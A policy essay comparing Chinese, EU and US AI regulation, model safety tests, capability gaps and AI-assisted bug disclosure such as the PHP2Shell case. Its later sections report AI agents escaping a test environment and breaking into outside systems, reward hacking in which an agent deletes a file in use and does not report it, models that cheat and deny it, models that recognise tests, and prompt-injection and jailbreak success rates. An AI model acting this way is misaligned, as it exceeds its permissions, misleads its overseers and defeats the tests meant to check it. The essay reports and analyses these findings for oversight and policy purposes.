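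China set up its algorithm registry early, but four years later the registry is still based on a ministry rule, which ranks below a law passed by the legislature. Zhi wants the legislature to move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher law, to give these requirements more authority and make them easier to enforce.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has made a similar complaint. In an article published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, he wrote that AI is developing faster than laws, ethical standards and governance mechanisms, which makes effective regulation harder. He made this point under disruption to the way society is governed, the fifth of six kinds of risk the article describes. Gardels quoted the first three, on political rumours, cyberattacks and espionage. The other two are foreign restrictions on technology and changes in warfare.

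China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists what he asked for:

- closer coordination between government departments, and stronger security reviews
- a platform for supervising AI security, to monitor risks and give early warnings
- more research into AI trends, chips and basic software
- faster progress on specific laws for AI research, development, use and oversight

One of China's most powerful officials says the law is behind, which doesn't fit well with the theory that authoritarian states make rules quickly. He also has a motive to say so, because a ministry that wants new powers will tend to describe gaps those powers would fill. But his call for better coordination suggests that Chinese departments, like American ones, don't automatically work together.

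None of the six headings is about an AI system escaping human control. Chen's main worry about American frontier models is how other people could use them. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. In Cowhig's translation (2026) of the article, Chen also ties security closely to growth, saying he wants security and efficient governance to promote AI's "sound and orderly development".

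### Europe's postponements

The EU was slow to pass the AI Act and has since delayed parts of it. Rules for most high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help police, were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Employers and police forces will have had more than six and a half years to prepare, counting from the Act's first draft.

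The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that European standards bodies were late with the technical standards companies needed and the Commission was late with guidance. The code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May 2025, came out in July. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI companies, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission whom to contact, according to Gao's (2026) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

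The EU passed the Omnibus in 231 days, a fifth of the time it had spent on the AI Act. Both laws went through the same institutions with the same number of veto players, so veto players alone can't explain the difference. An approaching deadline helped, and lawmakers agree more easily to give companies more time than to give them new duties.

The Omnibus also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, and gives the Commission's AI Office more power over companies that build products on their own models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a Commission review had identified the gap on sexual images in May 2026. The ban applied from 2 December, so the EU closed the gap in about six months. But the Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff. Companies now only have to support employees' learning about AI, not ensure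 that they understand it well enough.

The most important fact about the Omnibus for AI security is that it did not postpone the duties of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models.

### Which rules cover the most serious dangers

The rules China made quickly mostly regulate what people see. The registry covers algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. A company with such an algorithm must tell the CAC its type and function within ten working days of launching the service, and must submit a security self-assessment. The 2023 measures on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The labelling rules require visible labels for users and hidden ones that software can read.

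China's rules on AI companions show that political control is not the only aim. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026), the final version narrowed or clarified several provisions of the draft but strengthened the protection of children. Chinese regulators listen to comments on their drafts, at least on subjects like this one.

The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 sets out how judges should decide who pays when AI causes harm. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor, summarises it in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026). A company is generally liable only if it was at fault, and judges should consider how the system was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent the technology is. A provider whose system generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy becomes liable if it doesn't act promptly after a complaint.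 Zou adds that courts will have to work out case by case what counts as autonomy. The opinion may eventually give companies a reason to control their AI agents, but only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued.

China addresses loss of control, mainly in documents that carry no penalties. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes a September 2024 AI safety framework that covered the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". TC260, the committee that drafted the framework, sets technical standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the committee's practice guides as practical help rather than binding regulation.

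The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. But under Chinese law, only laws, regulations and ministry rules can create administrative penalties, so guidelines can't introduce fines on their own.

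In the EU, the equivalent duties are binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act also bans certain kinds of manipulation, but it has no rule like China's on socialist values.

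California's law is similar in scope. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

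The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. The Take It Down Act concerns intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The government's main arrangement with frontier developers is a voluntary accord from September 2026. That same month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI safety board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

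China was the first to make binding rules for public-facing AI, but the EU made binding rules on the risks that could do the most damage before China did.

### What governments mean by safety

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared the vocabulary of official documents from China, the EU and the United States between 2023 and 2025. Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text, recorded which terms appeared in the window together, and scored each pair:

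association = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 if the two terms always appear together, 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. Guo and Zhang used the scores to build a network of terms for each government. They took the terms with the most connections as a sign of what the government was trying to regulate, and the terms with the best-connected neighbours as a sign of how it did so.

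| Government | Most connected term | Term with the best-connected neighbours | Term closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk | Conformity assessment | Health (0.52) |
| United States | Risk | Education | Robustness (0.38) |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Generated content | Stability (0.24) |

One analysis concludes that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep in line with political order. On this view, agreements on "AI safety" will run into difficulty because the three governments are regulating different things under the same name.

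The part about China fits the content of its binding rules, but some of the other evidence is thin. If the window advances one word at a time, each isolated word appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest term, each appear in just 15 American windows, so each apparently occurs only once in the American texts. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, which suggests about nine occurrences. The American sample also includes Biden's executive order, which was no longer in force by the end of the period.

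Translation is another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it will appear near words about threats and public order more often than the English word "safety" does. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from enforcement, and that their study of three jurisdictions over three years gives only a snapshot.

The strongest conclusion is also overstated. China's safety framework and the EU's rules both mention loss of control, so the two governments share at least one concern, though they give it different legal force. The networks also don't divide neatly by regime type, since the EU and the United States differ from each other about as clearly as either differs from China.

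### Enforcement on record

China has the longer record of enforcement. The CAC regularly publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed their filings, including one for September and October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. In late 2025 its Shanghai office ran a special campaign to make generative AI companies comply, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. A company that must file before offering a service has a strong reason to obey. But these filings and campaigns concern services offered to the public, so they offer little evidence about how well a developer controls an unreleased model.

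China's amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about €1.25 million) for network operators whose failures have especially serious consequences. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the transparency rules. Only the European fine would matter much to a company the size of OpenAI or Alibaba, but Chinese regulators can also apply pressure in other ways, such as suspending a service.

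The EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and remove a model from the market. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The AI Office acted quickly once it had the power. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Mills dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. A request for information is a modest measure, but it gives an outside authority a legal right to an answer.

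### The Pentagon's 30-day instruction

Democracies can also adopt AI quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline is shorter than any interval between draft and adoption in the table of rules. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* connects the order to a fear that authoritarian states adopt AI faster. It gives the hypothetical example of the Chinese government choosing a model on Monday and having it running nationwide by Friday.

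Enow sees the order as a way to move faster without giving up democratic checks, because Congress still oversees the Pentagon and existing law still applies. This is a fair point about legality, but it doesn't settle whether a month is enough to find out how a new model behaves in military use. Outside researchers often need longer than that to find a serious fault, and their independent testing is of little help to a buyer that has to install the model before they finish.

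Security is another argument for the deadline. If attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, defenders who wait a year for approval will be using much weaker tools. The same 30-day deadline applies to a model that searches the Pentagon's own software for flaws and to one that helps choose targets, but it makes more sense for the first, because a mistake in choosing targets could kill people.

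The order also suggests that checks and balances slow some decisions in a democracy more than others. An American president can push the armed forces to adopt frontier AI within a month, while Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the same models. In the American system, far more people and institutions can block a statute that restrains AI than an order that speeds up its use.

### Escaped agents and the research exemption

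In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer it also emerged that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. EU rules on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by then. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

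The AI Office has since sent formal requests to both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office's first requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

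Existing laws may not cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers an agent that escapes during a test. China's 2023 measures similarly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. But it treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk, so a break-in that harmed only computers might not qualify.

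An early rule can therefore leave out the most dangerous stage of development, while a later one may include it. The dates show that Chinese regulators respond to new products sooner than the EU does, but not whether Chinese developers lose control of their systems less often, because no regulator in either place publishes a reliable count of such incidents. It would be more useful for governments to require companies to report when they noticed that a system had escaped, when they told the authorities, and when they fixed the cause.

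## Tests of AI models and reviews of their developers

There is no reliable count of incidents, so the best evidence on whether Chinese developers are less careful than American ones comes from testing their models and reading what they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic do better than Chinese developers on most of these measures. But some American models do worse than Chinese ones, so the results point more to differences between companies than to a difference between regimes.

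### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan, an American AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tests measures reward hacking by agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for example, by tampering with the program that marks the agent's work or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

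Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 such scenarios, running each version five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Z.ai and Moonshot (China), Nvidia (US) among them | 16.6% to 44.1% |
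| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Chinese models' cheating rates fall within the range of the American models' rates. Two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions. A developer's choices from one model to the next can easily outweigh any effect that regime type has on cheating.

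Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Two developers are too few to represent China. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason not to offend them. But it pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and it keeps the test questions private so developers can't train on them.

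The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested five American frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Open weights as a rival explanation

Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. It reports the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, 94.3%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best, 2.3%.

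These figures look more extreme than the chance that a single attack works. If all 15 attacks were independent and equally effective, the chance p that one succeeds would satisfy:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^15

This gives about 17% for Nvidia's model, 7% for Moonshot's and 0.2% for Google's. The order stays the same, with an American model last.

Both of the weakest models have open weights, and open-weight models generally did much worse than closed ones on this test. Comparing Chinese models with the best American ones therefore also means comparing open models with closed ones. Comparing Moonshot, a Chinese company, with Nvidia is fairer, and Moonshot did better on prompt injection.

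Even comparing only open models may miss some of the regime's effect. If Chinese policy encourages companies to release weights, any resulting loss of safety is partly due to that policy. But companies could also release weights for commercial reasons. A company with slightly weaker models can win users by releasing them for free, as Nvidia's and Amazon's open models also suggest.

Open weights increase the risk of misuse more than other risks. On Gray Swan's test of whether models can be made to help with chemical weapons, a single attempt to get round GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeds 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can close the account of someone who keeps trying, but a person who has downloaded an open model can try without limit, or retrain it to stop refusing.

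Outsiders can test open-weight Chinese models with the safeguards removed, but they need the company's help to do this with most American frontier models. Researchers may publish more about flaws in Chinese models partly because they can examine them more closely.

### Models that recognise a test

Test scores are also reliable only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Some models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research company Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro's written reasoning included a statement that the test scenario was probably fictional.

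American models developed evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when they are being tested, earlier than Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese models rising from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. This could bias comparisons. If American models recognise more tests, their lower rates of cheating may partly reflect better behaviour when they recognise a test. And if a Chinese developer's scores improve over the next year, its models might have become safer or only better at recognising tests.

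### American government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. When requests used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

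This is the strongest evidence for a difference between the two countries' models, but it concerns one Chinese developer and is more than a year old. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was less one-sided. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI and administers the controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in Chinese models scoring poorly. CAISI also measures censorship. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from late 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This is a defect for anyone who wants honest answers about Chinese politics, but it has little to do with whether the model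 would help an attacker.

A joint evaluation with the UK is harder to dismiss as American advocacy, and its method is public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards writing a working program that exploits each one. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which the attacker must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

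| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to take full control | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if given initial access to their networks.

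American models are more dangerous on these numbers, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tested tasks. A comparison of safety has to consider both capabilities and safeguards, because a weak model without safeguards may do less harm than a strong model whose safeguards fail.

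Chinese models are also getting stronger quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is a warning sign for loss of control, though OpenAI's agents failed far more seriously in July, when they broke out of their test and attacked a real company.

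### Chinese assessments

Chinese institutions test for many of the same dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The paper covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. In each area, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk would be intolerable.

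No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. It tested Chinese and American models, and the results showed no clear pattern by country.

These findings show that Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously, even though official propaganda has dismissed Western warnings about it. But the findings are poor evidence about current models, because the reassuring result for cyberattacks dates from a year before Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company. The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it develops its own models and depends on state funding.

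Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, helped the laboratory write the underlying framework. In late 2025 it also began monitoring about 50 models from 15 American, Chinese and European developers. It tests both what the models can do in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and how well they refuse harmful requests. This combination is sensible because it would fairly assess both a capable model with good safeguards and a weak model with none. However, a consultancy may want to win business from the developers it rates, as Gray Swan does.

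China's industry ministry began building its own safety benchmark in 2026. Unlike Concordia and Gray Swan, the ministry can require companies to take a test. But outsiders will learn from the benchmark only if the ministry publishes the scores and enough of the method for them to check. If it does not publish the results, the benchmark may still improve Chinese models, but foreign researchers would see the improvement only in their own tests.

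### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, grades companies instead of models. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, eight outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people), governance, and information sharing. The experts used public documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies.

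Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety. As in Gray Swan's results, three American companies lead, and the other American companies score about the same as their Chinese rivals. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it has a reason to grade every company severely, but no obvious reason to favour American ones.

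More seriously, the index rewards disclosure. Suppose two developers run the same tests for dangerous capabilities and get the same results. One publishes them and the other files them with a regulator. The first will get the better grade, although the models are equally safe. The institute acknowledged in the index's previous edition that publishing and self-regulation are less common among Chinese companies, which already face binding rules and so have less need for voluntary ones.

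A good argument for counting disclosure anyway is that outsiders can't correct problems they can't see. But advocates of the democratic approach need to prove that argument, and an index that counts openness as part of safety can't be evidence that openness makes AI safer.

The index is good evidence on the narrower question of who publishes more. When it appeared, all five American companies had published a safety framework, which describes the capabilities that would be too dangerous and what the company would do if it found them. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also release long reports with their main models, including results of tests of whether the models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. California's frontier AI law has since made some of this disclosure mandatory.

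The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on ExploitBench and CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, and withheld the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

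Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only the service that Z.ai runs, since someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's method gave defenders a two-week head start, while a company can keep a registration requirement in place for as long as it wants.

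### The capability gap

Whether China is close behind matters both for security and for the claim that centralised capacity helps a state to build AI. The usual method is to find the earliest American model that performed about as well as a new Chinese one, and count the months between their releases. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from many tests into one score for ability. On their scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

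odds of success = 10^((model's ability − task's difficulty) / 400)

If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance.

Estimates of the gap vary with the model, the test and the tester. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest recent estimate, eight months. DeepSeek's own technical paper put it at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. For cyberattacks, Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and calculated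 on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

| Date | Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | About 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, reasoning and agent tasks | 3 to 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyberattacks | About 4 |
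| October 2026 | Open-weight models | Epoch AI, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general benchmarks | About 3 |

The figures for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the American models that CAISI judged similar. The table doesn't show a steady trend, because the rows measure different things. Developers can also prepare for well-known public benchmarks, which may be why DeepSeek's estimate is shorter than CAISI's. All the estimates leave out unreleased American models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves is probably greater.

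A gap of three to eight months is small for an industry that has had to work around American export controls on advanced chips. It does not establish the claim for centralised capacity, because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek compete with one another and none of these measurements shows that state direction helped them. Good engineers under pressure to use fewer chips could have produced the same result, as could distillation of American models, which would make it easier to follow closely than to overtake.

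The American lead also doesn't show that democracies are better at developing AI, because China might have caught up without the chip controls. The controls are themselves a case of a democracy using central power to direct an industry. China is ahead in open-weight models. Raschka estimated that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best closed models, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind.

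The gap between the release of a leading model and the publication of open weights with similar abilities gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A hospital that started fixing its systems when Mythos 5 came out therefore had about five months before anyone could download a model with a similar ability to attack them. UK AISI had estimated the gap for cyberattacks at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026.

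## How governments and companies have worked together on AI security

Even with five months' warning, a hospital depends on other people to find and fix the flaws in its software. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but fixing them still takes skilled people, many of them volunteers. Until a flaw is fixed, someone has to decide who else may know about it. Democracies mostly leave that decision to the finder and the software's maker, while China's rules require flaws to be reported to the state within two days.

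### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software. When a model finds a possible flaw, a person checks that it is real, and Anthropic reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. They write and release a fix, usually with a public notice telling users to update.

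Anthropic lists the software flaws it reports in a public ledger but leaves out a project's name until the project has fixed the flaw. According to Openwall (2026), an open-source security site that quoted the ledger, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by 22 May 2026 and knew of 97 fixes. The company had found many more possible flaws, but human review was the slowest step.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The fixed share had fallen from 6% to 4%, and maintainers had received about 29 extra reports for every extra fix since May. The true share may be a little higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. More than 21,000 possible flaws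 were still waiting when VulnCheck reviewed the ledger, and software makers and open-source projects were telling the company that reports were overwhelming them.

It is hard to tell how much safer Glasswing has made anyone. In an early count, VulnCheck found 40 public flaw records that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. In August VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of known flaws was rising steeply but the number that attackers used was not. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difference. If Garrity is right, most of the backlog isn't hurting anyone yet, but it is still a liability because a spy who stole Anthropic's unpublished reports could choose from thousands of unfixed flaws.

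### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in.

A developer had seen signs of the more serious flaw two years earlier, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developer was fixing a problem found by an outside audit of PHP in 2024, which Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a government body, had paid for. The flaw was in how PHP handles running out of memory, and nobody could show how to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the small security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose one. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

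AI then made the danger obvious. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later it reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz, another security company, followed on 24 August. According to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), the fix changed 390 files, with the first version dated 25 September and the last 18 October.

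Many people had to keep the flaws secret in the meantime, because the companies that package PHP for users needed the fix in advance so that everyone could update at once. The release was planned for 22 October, but the flaws' official identifiers began circulating online two days earlier. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The foundation brought the release forward by only one day, because many users would have had no easy way to install a fix that was still being packaged.

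Early on 21 October one of the packagers, Chainguard, gave its customers the fix before the official release. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. But Arghire (2026) gives Lorenc some support in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dating the first attempted attacks to 17 October, before the public leak.

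A leak was always fairly likely. If 50 organisations need advance notice and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Notifying only ten organisations lowers that to about 10%, but more users then have to wait for a packaged fix.

The result was much better than people feared. Attackers made millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by the day after the release, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cyber security agency.) By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass attack. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concludes that defenders largely averted one.

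Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline in the response, including those of Japanese banks, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle that question, because it could mean either that the response worked or that the danger was exaggerated. The danger also remains. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions of PHP too old to receive the fix, and an estimate by Cisco's researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get one.

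The case supports, with a qualification, the theory that many observers find faults sooner. Three organisations reported the same fault within two weeks, although Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme and may have used similar models. But one observer had already found the fault in 2024, and PHP lacked the money and authority to act on the finding. When a team works by consensus, any member can block a decision, so civil society can suffer from the same paralysis that Gardels sees in legislatures. The security team has since begun to move towards majority decisions.

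### China's rules on reporting flaws

China's Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry and police ministry issued rules on software flaws in July 2021. Since that September, companies that provide network products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require them to.

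The rules also bar researchers from revealing a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, unless the authorities agree that early disclosure is necessary, and from publishing tools designed to exploit the flaw. No one may pass details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

Some of this is ordinary good practice. Western researchers also usually wait for a fix, and a legal ban might have deterred Calif from making its video or Chainguard from releasing early. The two-day limit is more controversial. PHP took 71 days to publish a fix after Calif's report. If PHP had been a Chinese company's product, officials would have known how to break into most of the world's websites for about 69 of those days. If Calif had been Chinese, it could have warned the PHP project but perhaps not the foreign companies that packaged the fix.

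*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces where the reports go. The industry ministry shares them with China's national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Other partners identified in the study include a contractor to the Chinese military and a university centre that researches attack methods.

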